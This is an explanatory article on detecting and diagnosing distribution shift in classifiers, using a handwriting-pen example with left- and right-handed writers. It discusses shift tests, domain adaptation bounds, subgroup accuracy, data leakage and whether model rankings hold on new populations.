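| Method | 10 images | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's outputs | 19 | 47 | 51 | 70 | 79 |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3 | 26 | 41 | 54 | 72 |
| MMD on the untrained network's 32 numbers | 20 | 40 | 45 | 61 | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14 | 22 | 32 | 55 | not run |
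| Domain classifier | 1 | 11 | 28 | 51 | 67 |

KS tests on the classifier's outputs were the best method overall. The domain classifier did badly on small samples, presumably because it must learn the difference from half of the images before testing for it on the other half. MMD had no clear advantage over separate KS tests, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues because the Bonferroni correction is so strict.

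These percentages depend on which changes the researchers chose. With KS tests on the outputs, they detected large changes more than half the time with only 20 images, medium ones with 500 and small ones with 10,000. They detected the faintest noise only 10 per cent of the time, even with 10,000 images. They detected a label shift, created by removing examples of one class, 40 per cent of the time with 1,000 images and 70 per cent with 10,000.

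The share of affected images mattered just as much. If a change affected half the images, 50 images were enough to detect it more than half the time. If it affected only one image in ten, detection took about 1,000 images. Left-handers make up about a tenth of the population, so a developer who pools the signals of all new users is looking for a difference in only a small part of the sample. Comparing left-handers' signals separately would require far fewer letters, but the developer would have to know who is left-handed.

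### Why the classifier's outputs work so well

The number of tests is probably part of the explanation. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each test to 0.005 with ten outputs and to 0.00006 with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The classifier has also learned to respond to differences that distinguish the classes and to ignore much of the rest, so a shift may stand out more clearly in its outputs than in the pixels.

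Label shift changes a classifier's answers for a mathematical reason, which Rabanser and colleagues take from earlier work by Lipton and others. Suppose a classifier answers "u" for 90 per cent of true "u"s and 20 per cent of true "v"s. If both letters are equally common, it answers "u" 55 per cent of the time. If three in four of these letters are "u", as happens when people switch from writing out the alphabet to writing English, it answers "u" 72.5 per cent of the time. As long as the inputs within each class stay the same, any change in the class frequencies must change the frequencies of the answers, unless the classifier's mistakes make different mixtures of classes produce the same answer frequencies, as when it answers "u" equally often for both letters.

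Rabanser and colleagues found that the method also worked for shifts that don't meet this condition, such as rotated images. When they tested only which class the classifier chose, instead of its full set of probabilities, the detection rate with 10,000 images fell from 79 to 57 per cent.

A shift also may not show up in the outputs, because a classifier gives many different inputs the same output. In an extreme case, a recogniser might misread every left-handed "u" as a "v" and every left-handed "v" as a "u", with its usual confidence. If the two letters were equally common, the distribution of its outputs would not change. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such cases are easy to construct but speculate that they are very rare when nobody is trying to deceive the system.

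### A limit on the error for new users

None of these distances is an error rate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a theorem that connects the two. It applies to problems with two classes, such as telling "n" from "h". In the usual terms, the source is the training population and the target is the new one:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

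The source error is the classifier's error on the training population, which the developer can estimate with a held-out test. The other two terms depend on the family of classifiers the developer is choosing from, such as all linear classifiers.

The divergence d measures how differently classifiers in that family can behave in the two populations. Any two classifiers from the family disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs of classifiers, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

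The last term, λ, is the source error plus the target error of the best joint classifier, the member of the family for which that sum is lowest. If λ is large, no classifier in the family works well for both populations.

The proof starts from the fact that when the trained classifier is wrong about a target input, either the best joint classifier is also wrong or the two disagree. The trained classifier's target error is therefore at most the joint classifier's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than the rate on source inputs. When the two disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so the source rate is at most the sum of their source errors. The trained classifier's target error is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the joint classifier's source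 and target errors.

Some papers, including the adaptation paper by Ott and colleagues, write the bound with d instead of ½d. With the definition of d given here, that version is also true but less precise.

### When the bound says nothing

Suppose a domain classifier can tell left-handers' signals from right-handers' with 95 per cent accuracy. Its error is 0.05, so the proxy distance is 2(1 − 2 × 0.05) = 1.8. If we use this as the divergence, the bound adds half of it, 0.9, to the source error. With a source error of 0.15, the target error is then at most 1.05 + λ. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound provides no information.

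A bound below 1 can be useless too, because random guessing between two classes has an error of 0.5. With a source error of 15 per cent and λ equal to 0, the bound is below 0.5 only if the divergence is less than 0.7. That corresponds to a domain classifier with less than 67.5 per cent accuracy, so the populations have to be quite hard to tell apart for the bound to be useful.

The proxy distance is also only a lower bound on d, the divergence in the theorem, as Ben-David and colleagues point out. A trained domain classifier may not be the best one in its family, and even the best one measures a simpler quantity that can be smaller than d. A guarantee would need an upper bound on d, which is intractable to compute even for linear classifiers. A proxy of 1.8 implies that d is about 1.8 or more, so the theorem's bound is too high to be informative, but a proxy of 0.2 doesn't guarantee that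 the theorem's bound is low.

When developers estimate the divergence from samples, the theorem needs one more term to allow for chance:

4 √( (2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each population, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. A linear classifier that uses all 832 numbers from the pen has a VC dimension of 833. With 2,270 letters from each group and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the extra term is about 10, even though the error can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 50 million letters from each group.

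Ben-David and colleagues tested the theorem's general predictions on Amazon reviews of five types of product, using a linear classifier to decide whether each review was positive or negative. The target was clothing reviews. To measure how far each other product type was from clothing, they trained a linear domain classifier to tell the two sets of reviews apart. Training on more distant product types gave higher errors on clothing, as the theory suggests, so the measure helped to rank the sources. It didn't predict the size of the error, however. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, which put the bound above the error rate expected from guessing.

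This ranking worked in a favourable case. Words such as "brilliant" and "waste" mean much the same in reviews of any product, so one classifier can do well on all of them. λ is therefore small, and Ben-David and colleagues left it out of their calculation.

Developers can't assume that λ is small when two populations attach different labels to the same input. In the extreme case, the populations produce identical inputs but always give them opposite labels. A classifier can then have a source error of 0 and a target error of 1, even though the divergence is 0. The failure is entirely due to λ, and unlabelled data can't reveal it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) confirms that measuring λ usually requires at least some labels from the target population. Developers can train a classifier on labelled data from both populations and add its error rates on the two. The total can't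 be less than λ, so a low total is evidence that λ is small.

Making the two populations look more alike doesn't necessarily tighten the bound, because λ can rise as the divergence falls. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier experiment with a network trained to produce features that a domain classifier can't separate. The best joint error on those features was much higher than on the features of an ordinary pretrained network. A network can make two groups look alike by discarding information, including information it needs to tell the classes apart.

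### Large shifts can be harmless and small ones harmful

Rabanser and colleagues found two clear cases of harmless shift. One used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The researchers trained a classifier on views of one side of each object and tested it on views of the other. Their tests for shift easily detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views.

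The second case was MNIST's own division into training and test data. The tests detected a shift there too, and the digits that the domain classifier found most distinctive were often sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A KS test on the pixels gave a probability of about 3 in 10 billion that the difference would arise by chance alone, but the shift did not noticeably reduce accuracy. A difference is not surprising, since the two sets come from different writers, and the probability was calculated as if every digit were independent.

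A small shift can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than a large one. Suppose a classifier tells "n" from "h" only by the height of the first stroke. In the training population, this height is 3 mm for an "n" and 5 mm for an "h", so the classifier uses a cut-off of 4 mm. New users make every stroke 2 mm taller. The Wasserstein distance is only 2 mm, but the classifier now reads every "n" as an "h", and if the letters are equally common, its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. If the same users also held the pen at the opposite angle, the sensor readings would change far more, but the change in angle would not affect a classifier that uses only stroke height.

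This example involves concept shift, because a 5 mm stroke means "h" in one population and "n" in the other. Without concept shift, P(y | x) is the same in both populations, and the overall error can't rise by more than the largest difference between the populations in the probability of any set of inputs. If that difference is 0.03, the overall error can rise by at most three percentage points, but all of the increase could occur in one small group of users.

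To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having a person label the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new population, then measuring the original classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this method separated harmful shifts from harmless ones and required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the inputs. They acknowledge that having someone available to supply correct labels is a strong assumption.

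The most distinctive inputs aren't typical of the new population, though, so the classifier may be less accurate on them than it is overall. Labelling a random selection gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy and may not take much work. If 50 left-handers each wrote one random letter for a recogniser with a true accuracy of 44 per cent, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 points, which is small enough to distinguish 44 per cent from 77 per cent. When the drop in accuracy is large, testing the classifier directly can therefore be simpler than measuring the distance between the populations.

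### Splitting a drop in accuracy into its causes

Once a developer has labels from both populations, it is possible to estimate how much of a drop comes from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in what they mean. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method for this. Because one can compare P(y | x) only for inputs that occur in both populations, they define a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

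s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) is how common an input x is in the training population, and q(x) is how common it is in the new one. If either is 0, s(x) is also 0.

Suppose, for example, that the pen records four kinds of movement and we know how often a recogniser trained on right-handers misreads each one.

| Movement | Share of right-handers' letters | Share of left-handers' letters | Share in the shared distribution | Error on right-handers | Error on left-handers |
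|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 60% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Curved | 20% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Made only by right-handers | 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% | none to measure |
| Made only by left-handers | 0% | 20% | 0% | none to measure | 80% |

The overall error is 14 per cent for right-handers and 48 per cent for left-handers, a rise of 34 points. The method divides this into three steps:

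1. Change the mix of movements from the right-handers' to the shared one, but keep the right-handers' error rates. The error rises from 14 to 20 per cent because curved movements, which are harder, become more common.
2. Keep the shared mix and switch to the left-handers' error rates. The error rises from 20 to 30 per cent because the same curved movement more often stands for a letter that the recogniser doesn't expect.
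3. Keep the left-handers' error rates and change to their mix of movements. The error rises from 30 to 48 per cent, partly because of movements that no right-hander made.

The steps therefore add 6, 10 and 18 points. The first and third come from a change in the inputs, and the second comes from a change in P(y | x).

Cai and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that predicts from demographic information whether a person has a job. Trained on census data from West Virginia, it was 70 per cent accurate there and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland. Accuracy might have dropped because Maryland has more people of the kinds that are hard to classify in either state, because people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of having a job in the two states, or because Maryland has kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia. Giving more weight to some of the West Virginia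 data could help with the first problem but not with the other two.

In real data, p(x) and q(x) are unknown, so Cai and colleagues estimate the shared distribution with a domain classifier. When the two samples are the same size, each training example is weighted by the estimated probability that it came from the new population, and each new example by the estimated probability that it came from the training population. Inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to their own population therefore get weights near zero, while inputs that could have come from either get larger weights. The developer needs enough labels from the new population to measure errors, which is fewer than training a new model would require.

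The division depends partly on the choice of shared distribution, although Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions didn't change much under other definitions. They also warn against reading much into how the total for changed inputs divides between the first and third steps. The method can use a network's internal features instead of the raw inputs, which makes it practical for images. Cai and colleagues applied it to satellite photographs to investigate why a popular adaptation method did no better than ordinary training.

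The method would be harder to apply to the pen recordings. If a domain classifier can separate left-handers from right-handers almost perfectly, very few letters have any weight in the shared distribution, and the estimate for the second step depends on those few. The method could still show that the two groups have little in common, which would be a reason to collect more letters from left-handers instead of reweighting those from right-handers.

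Which kind of change matters more probably depends on the type of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which examines 7,650 shifts between places in three tabular datasets, contrasts tables with images. People usually agree on what a picture shows, so most shifts in image data are in the inputs. Changes in P(y | x) are common in tables because the table leaves out something that affects the answer. For example, two people with the same age and education may have different chances of a job because of a local factory that the table doesn't record.

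Pen signals may be more like tables in this respect, because the 13 streams don't record which hand is writing. If the same movement stands for different letters depending on the hand, P(y | x) will differ between the groups. Cai and colleagues suggest looking for an extra input that makes the relationship stable again. For the pen, one candidate is a setting where users state which hand they write with, but a recogniser could learn to use it only from training data that includes both hands.

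## Why can a good accuracy figure hide the failure?

An accuracy figure is an average over the people in the test set. If few of them belong to a group that the classifier fails, the average barely falls, and if none do, it doesn't fall at all. Some figures are also too high because people in the test set supplied training data. Developers often choose the model with the highest accuracy, and that works for many new populations, but for others it's the wrong model.

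### Averaging over a small group

SWAG, the best method in the letter tests by Klaß and colleagues, read 76.96 per cent of lowercase letters correctly for new right-handers and 44.19 per cent for left-handers. If left-handers wrote 10 per cent of the test letters, its overall accuracy would be

0.9 × 76.96 + 0.1 × 44.19 = 73.7 per cent

The recogniser's overall accuracy of 73.7 per cent is only 3.3 points below its accuracy on right-handers alone. A recogniser that read 73.7 per cent of each writer's letters correctly would have the same overall score, so a developer can't tell the two recognisers apart from that figure.

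The overall error limits how high the error for any one group can be. If the overall error is E and the group supplies a share s of the test data, the group's error is at most E/s, because at worst every mistake falls on that group. With 95 per cent accuracy overall, a group that supplies 10 per cent of the data could have an error rate as high as 0.05/0.1, or 50 per cent. If the group supplies 5 per cent or less, the classifier could misclassify every example from it and still be 95 per cent accurate overall.

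Averaging can also make a harmful update look like an improvement. Suppose a new version of the recogniser gains one point of accuracy on right-handers and loses eight on left-handers. If 10 per cent of users are left-handed, overall accuracy rises by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 points, and a developer who looks only at that figure may release it.

Small test sets often contain no left-handers. If one person in ten is left-handed, a random sample of ten writers has none 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). A sample needs 29 writers for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one left-hander, and about 90 for the same chance of including at least five.

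### Thousands of letters from nine people

Calculating accuracy separately for left-handers solves the averaging problem, but the result may be much less precise than you would expect from the number of letters. The nine left-handers supplied 2,270 letters. If these were independent, a measured accuracy of 44.19 per cent would have a 95 per cent margin of error of two percentage points. They aren't independent, because a recogniser that misreads one of a person's letters is more likely to misread their others.

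Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent letters that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of letters, m is the number of letters per writer and ρ is the correlation between results for two letters by the same writer. If ρ is 0, the letters are independent. If ρ is 1, the recogniser gets either all of a writer's letters right or none of them, so each writer counts as a single letter.

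The average left-hander supplied 2,270/9 = 252 letters. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is

2,270 / (1 + 251 × 0.1) = 87

The margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.4419 × 0.5581 / 87) = 0.104

or about 10 points. The table shows how the result depends on the assumed correlation.

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of letters | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
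| 0 | 2,270 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 167 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 87 | 10.4 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 17.9 |

Here, even a correlation of 0.1 means that accuracy varies between writers with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Two other factors make the estimate less precise still. One writer supplied 524 of the letters, which reduces the effective number of letters from 87 to about 76. With only nine writers, the multiplier should also be 2.3 instead of 1.96, so the margin of error would be about 12 points even if they had all contributed equally.

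More letters from the same nine people would hardly help, because the effective number could never exceed 9/0.1 = 90. If 90 left-handers wrote 25 letters each, the total would be 2,250, almost the same as now, but the effective number would be about 660 and the margin of error under four points.

A developer may not notice the 3.3-point fall in overall accuracy because it is smaller than the margin of error. By the same arithmetic, that margin is about nine points with ten test writers, 100 letters from each and a correlation of 0.1. Testing ten different right-handers could easily change the figure by more than adding a left-hander does.

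### When the test reuses people

A writer-dependent test overestimates a classifier's accuracy on new users. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the classifier during training.

Prappo and colleagues measured the effect in their study of handedness in Bangla handwriting. Besides testing on new writers, they split the photographs without regard to who wrote them, so a writer could have some paragraphs in training and others in the test. Separately, they tried to identify which of the 42 writers wrote each paragraph.

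The table gives results in per cent. The first two columns of figures show balanced accuracy on single paragraphs, so the best method scores lower here than the 77.4 per cent it reached when it combined six paragraphs per writer.

| Information used | Handedness, new writers | Handedness, split by photograph | Writer correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines and directions of strokes | 59.1 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
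| Features from a pretrained image network | 67.2 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
| Edge directions and ink in a grid | 72.3 | 82.1 | 73.0 |
| Brightness of the photograph | 68.6 | 71.6 | 21.4 |

Methods that were better at recognising the writer gained more from the leak. A classifier that recognises someone's writing from a training paragraph can repeat that person's handedness label without learning anything about left-handed writing in general.

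The leak also changed which method looked best. Stroke outlines ranked first of the four methods when the researchers split the data by photograph, but last on new writers. A developer who relied on the photograph split would have chosen the least useful method for new people.

Leakage is most harmful when the classifier predicts a fact about the person, such as their handedness or a diagnosis, because it can then get the answer just by recognising the person. When the task is to read a letter, recognising the writer only helps the classifier allow for that person's habits. That may be why familiar right-handers had only a six-to-ten-point advantage in the pen tests, compared with 35 points for stroke outlines here.

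A test on new writers can still be unrealistic if it reuses words from training. *Enhancing IMU-Based Online Handwriting Recognition via Contrastive Learning with Zero Inference Overhead* (Li, Zanca and colleagues, 2026) reports results on OnHW-Words500, a collection of 500 words written with the STABILO pen. On the collection's two standard tests, the baseline network had a character error rate of 14.45 per cent with familiar writers and new words, and 7.33 per cent with new writers and familiar words.

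New writers were therefore easier for this network than new words. But someone who buys the pen will be a new writer who also writes new words, and neither test covers that combination. The 7.33 per cent could be far too optimistic for a buyer, even though no test writer appears in the training data. In the earlier word tests by Ott and colleagues, new writers were harder than familiar ones, so which test is easier may also depend on the network.

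### Groups that the benchmark leaves out

Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on the right-handed part of OnHW-Words500, which has 53 writers. This is understandable, since the word tests by Ott and colleagues had only two left-handers, too few to divide usefully into training and test groups. But it means that the "new writers" in Li and colleagues' results are always right-handed.

The same research group also restricted its data to right-handers in a second paper, *Tokenization vs. Augmentation* (Li, Zanca and colleagues, 2026). The group reduced the word error rate on new writers from 15.40 to 12.99 per cent by training the network to output pairs of letters as well as single ones. Both papers mention the restriction when describing the data but not in the abstract, although one abstract describes its method as suited to "unseen users" and the other reports better generalisation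 to "unseen writing styles". Readers who see only the abstracts could reasonably assume that the findings apply to left-handers.

Two papers from one research team show how a group of writers can disappear from a line of research, but not how common the practice is. Once researchers have published baseline scores for the right-handed subset, later researchers have to use the same subset to compare their methods fairly, and nobody learns whether the improvements help left-handers.

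The method that works best on one test may not work best on another. In *Tokenization vs. Augmentation*, the best method changed even between the two right-handed tests. Using letter pairs reduced errors for new writers but increased them for familiar writers with new words. Joining several recordings by one person into longer training examples reduced the character error rate for familiar writers from 14.86 to 9.73 per cent, but made little difference or did slight harm for new writers.

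### Groups that nobody labelled

Developers can calculate accuracy for each group only if the data includes each person's group. Researchers in medical imaging use the term "hidden stratification" for cases where a class contains unlabelled subgroups and the classifier does much worse on some of them.

Suppose a digit recogniser is right half the time on sevens with a bar through the stem and 99 per cent of the time on everything else. If one seven in ten has a bar, accuracy on sevens is 94.1 per cent. If all ten digits are equally common, overall accuracy is 98.5 per cent. People who always add the bar will have half their sevens misread, but a developer who checks each digit separately will see only that accuracy is lower on sevens, not that most of the errors come from barred ones.

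A dataset may also label writers by the wrong attribute. OnHW-chars records which hand each person used, but two left-handers may hold the pen differently. If the recogniser works for one grip and fails for another, the average accuracy for left-handers hides that failure, just as an overall average hides a failure on left-handers.

Developers can look for an unlabelled group by calculating accuracy for each writer, which requires only a record of who wrote each sample. For a writer whose true accuracy is 44 per cent, 100 letters give a margin of error of about 10 points, so that writer would stand out from those near 77 per cent. Developers could then look at what the lowest-scoring writers have in common.

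However, some writers will score badly by chance, and the more groups a developer compares, the lower the worst score is likely to be. The regional differences in reading postal codes had this problem. A developer who finds a pattern among the lowest scores therefore needs to check it on new people. Searching the scores also cannot reveal a group that is missing from the test data.

### Does the best model stay the best?

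A developer with no data from left-handers might hope that the best recogniser for right-handers is also the best for left-handers. Good evidence from image recognition supports this hope.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and the same instructions for labellers. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

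The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the model that had been first fell to third, AlexNet (an influential early network) stayed in 64th place, and a method older than modern neural networks stayed in 65th. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 (ImageNet, in per cent)

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 (CIFAR-10, in per cent)

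Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. The first was chance, which could account for only about one point on the new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. The second was that researchers may have spent years adjusting their models to suit the original test images. Later models, which had been adjusted more, should then have lost more accuracy, but they lost less. The third was a difference between the two sets of images. When Recht's team kept only the easiest new images, the models almost exactly recovered their original scores, so small choices in selecting images probably caused the drop.

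In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the same pattern holds for larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. They measured how well a straight line fit the results using R², the share of the variation in one accuracy that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

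| Training data | New data | R² | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new version of CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | A new version of ImageNet | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst-scoring region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

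The satellite result is especially relevant to groups of users because it is based on accuracy in the worst-scoring region rather than average accuracy. A model's ordinary test score predicted its worst-region accuracy very well. In experiments that varied model size, training time or the amount of training data, the two scores changed together and kept the same linear relationship.

### A strong correlation with a large drop

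The correlation measures how closely the models' accuracies on the two groups follow a line. That line can be far below equal accuracy, so the correlation doesn't mean that a model is safe to use on new people. Suppose three recognisers score 77, 80 and 85 per cent on right-handers and 44, 47 and 52 per cent on left-handers. The correlation is perfect, and a developer who picks the third has made the right choice, but that recogniser still misreads nearly half of what left-handers write.

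Improving accuracy on the original test may also be a slow way to close the gap. Based on the line fitted to the ImageNet results, a model would need 99.3 per cent accuracy on the original images to reach 90 per cent on the new ones. The best model Recht and colleagues tested had 82.9 per cent accuracy on the original images and 72.2 per cent on the new ones.

A developer needs labelled examples from left-handers to fit the line relating a model's accuracy on right-handers to its accuracy on left-handers. Once a few models have been tested on left-handers, the line can predict how others will do. Before that, the developer can at best guess that a better model for right-handers will also be better for left-handers, and can't tell how much less accurate it will be for left-handers.

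### Why the pattern is often so regular

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that produces a line. There are two equally common classes, and each class is a round cloud of points with a normal distribution. The centres of the clouds are at μ and −μ, and each has a standard deviation of σ in every direction. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of an input's features and chooses the class by its sign. If θ is its list of weights, scaled to length 1, its accuracy is

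Φ(θ·μ / σ)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For instance, Φ(0) is 50 per cent and Φ(1.645) is 95 per cent.

In the new population, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Here α shrinks or stretches the distance between the classes, γ changes the spread, and β is the size of a move in some direction Δ. Converting both accuracies back to standard deviations gives

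Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term depends on the classifier, because θ·Δ measures how much of the move Δ is along the classifier's weights θ. If Δ is a random direction and there are many features, θ·Δ is usually tiny. A pen recording has 832 numbers, so θ·Δ would typically be about 1/√832, or 0.035.

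Suppose α/γ is 0.7 and β/γσ is 1. A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy on the old population then has about 87.5 per cent on the new one, and a shift in a random direction changes that figure by less than a percentage point. A classifier with 80 per cent accuracy falls to about 72 per cent, so the first classifier is still the more accurate of the two.

The result is very different if the move isn't random. If Δ points directly against the first classifier's weights, θ·Δ is −1 and that classifier's accuracy falls from 95 to 56 per cent. Another classifier with the same original accuracy but different weights could lose much less. Miller and colleagues make the same point about an adversary who chooses the shift based on the models being tested.

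Left-handedness probably shifts the pen's readings in a consistent direction, because leaning the pen the other way changes the same few sensor streams for almost every letter. If training on right-handers leads some recognisers to rely on those streams more than others do, their accuracy on right-handers may be a poor predictor of how they rank on left-handers.

### When the ranking fails

Miller and colleagues found a clear exception in a dataset for detecting breast cancer in tissue images, where the new images come from a hospital absent from training. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. The range stayed wide when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so this shift may resemble a change in how people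 hold a pen more than a repeat of ImageNet does.

Part of the variation may come from having many similar images from the same slide or hospital. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by replacing varied images with altered copies of a few originals. Accuracy under shift varied much more when they did this to the test set than when they did it to the training set. A test set of letters by nine left-handers has the same problem, because the ranking of the models may depend on which nine people wrote the letters.

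The type of shift also matters. When the researchers added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. When they added noise in which neighbouring pixels and colours varied together as they do in real images, R² was 0.93. This fits their model, which predicts a linear relationship when the pattern of variation changes only in overall size.

Ranking models is also harder when their original accuracies are close. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested had original accuracies between 21 and 83 per cent, so it would take an unusual shift to put the worst ahead of the best. Developers usually choose between models that differ by a point or two. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, examined 3,000 designs of one type of image network. The designs' accuracies spanned an average of only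 1.39 points on ordinary ImageNet images but 3.80 points on altered images, and the span reached 11.85 points for one kind of shift.

Ho and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy is not a very good guide to accuracy under shift. Their study doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because a trend that is obvious over 60 points can be invisible over one or two. The researchers also extracted the designs from three large networks instead of training each one separately, so the designs shared many weights and may not represent the choices most developers face. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 described earlier also differed much less in accuracy on ordinary photographs than on pixelated ones.

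### When better scores mean worse results

Sometimes the models that do best on the training population do worst on others. In the earlier example of two cues, using stroke direction instead of letter shape gained 13 points on right-handers and lost 55 on left-handers. If a series of recognisers used direction for a growing share of letters and shape for the rest, they would lose about four points (55/13) on left-handers for each point gained on right-handers. A line plotting left-hander accuracy against right-hander accuracy would therefore slope downwards.

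If the recognisers instead differed in how well they read both cues, the line would slope upwards. The correlation therefore depends on how the models differ from one another as well as on the two populations.

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a shift of this kind with text classifiers, including one that detects drug abuse in medical notes. Each dataset combined texts from two sources. In the training data, positive cases were four times as common in one source as in the other, so the source was a useful clue to the answer. The test data reversed this ratio. During training, accuracy for the worst-scoring group rose quickly on data with the original ratio, but rose slowly or fell on data with the reversed ratio.

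The researchers then trained the best version on each dataset with five random seeds. Worst-group accuracy on the familiar mixture did not predict worst-group accuracy on the reversed one. So even a developer who checked each group's accuracy as well as the overall average would have had little help in choosing among the five. However, five runs of one model are too few and too similar to show how different models would rank.

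Tan and colleagues found that the test mixture was a better guide to worst-group accuracy. They varied the link between source and answer in steps, from stronger than in training to equally strong in the opposite direction, and measured accuracy at each step. The strength and direction of the link predicted worst-group accuracy with an R² of 0.86 to 0.97 on their three main datasets. Developers can make this prediction only if they know which source of variation will change and have labelled examples from both sources.

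Mistakes in the training labels can also turn the correlation negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used MNIST digits coloured so that the colour partly indicated whether a digit was below five, which the networks had to decide. They mislabelled some training images and trained the networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The new test data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and answer. Networks that did better on the familiar data also did better on the new data when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were wrong.

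They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region partly indicated the answer. The correlation was positive without wrong labels, but negative when there were wrong labels and the networks fitted them all. When the networks did not fit every label, it was positive again, though weaker. Misleading cues alone were not enough to reverse the correlation in these tests.

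To memorise a wrong label, a classifier has to use irrelevant details of the mislabelled example, because the relevant features indicate the right answer. This puts weight on many features that have nothing to do with the task. Each has little effect on familiar data, but when a shift changes many of them at once, their combined effect can outweigh that of the useful features.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier puts weight on k irrelevant features. For an input that it correctly assigns to the positive class, the probability of an error after the shift is at least

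1 − exp( −k(τγ − C/k)² / (2s²M²) )

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on irrelevant features, ignoring their signs, and γ is how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights. C is the classifier's largest positive score on familiar inputs, and s measures the random variation in the shift. The result holds only if C is no more than τγk, so the combined push must be at least as large as C.

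For example, if τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, s = 1 and C = 2, the probability of an error is at least 22 per cent with 50 irrelevant features and at least 99 per cent with 100. The pushes add up in proportion to the number of features, while the random variation partly cancels out and grows only with the square root of that number.

More data can make this worse. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, 1,000 examples contain 10 mistakes to memorise and 100,000 contain 1,000. In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, larger datasets always improved accuracy on the familiar population, but when some labels were wrong, they reduced accuracy on the shifted one.

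These results show that the ranking can reverse, but not that it often does. In the satellite experiment, the researchers added wrong labels with a probability of one half, far more than most developers would tolerate. Letters that people copy from a set list should have few wrong labels, so this mechanism seems unlikely to explain the pen results. Sanyal and colleagues also cite earlier work by Teney and others that found the positive pattern in most datasets and configurations.

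### When the correlation itself is misleading

Models that have failed completely can still produce a high R². Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (*Data Curation Matters*, 2025) trained models on census data from California to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on data from other places. They trained one set of models on the original tables and the other on lists of 4,096 numbers, each generated by a language model from a written description of one person.

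Many models in the second set gave the same answer for everyone. In one comparison with Puerto Rico, this happened for 61.58 per cent of the training configurations. A model that always predicts a low income has an accuracy equal to the share of people with low incomes, so all these models had the same pair of accuracies and fell on the same point on the graph. R² rose because so many models shared that point, even though the models that gave varied answers formed no clear line.

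Low incomes are also very common in Puerto Rico, so the models that ignored their input appeared among the most accurate there. Plotting a score that gives both classes equal weight exposed part of the problem but didn't remove the false correlation. A developer who wants to use the line therefore has to check that each model does more than repeat the most common answer.

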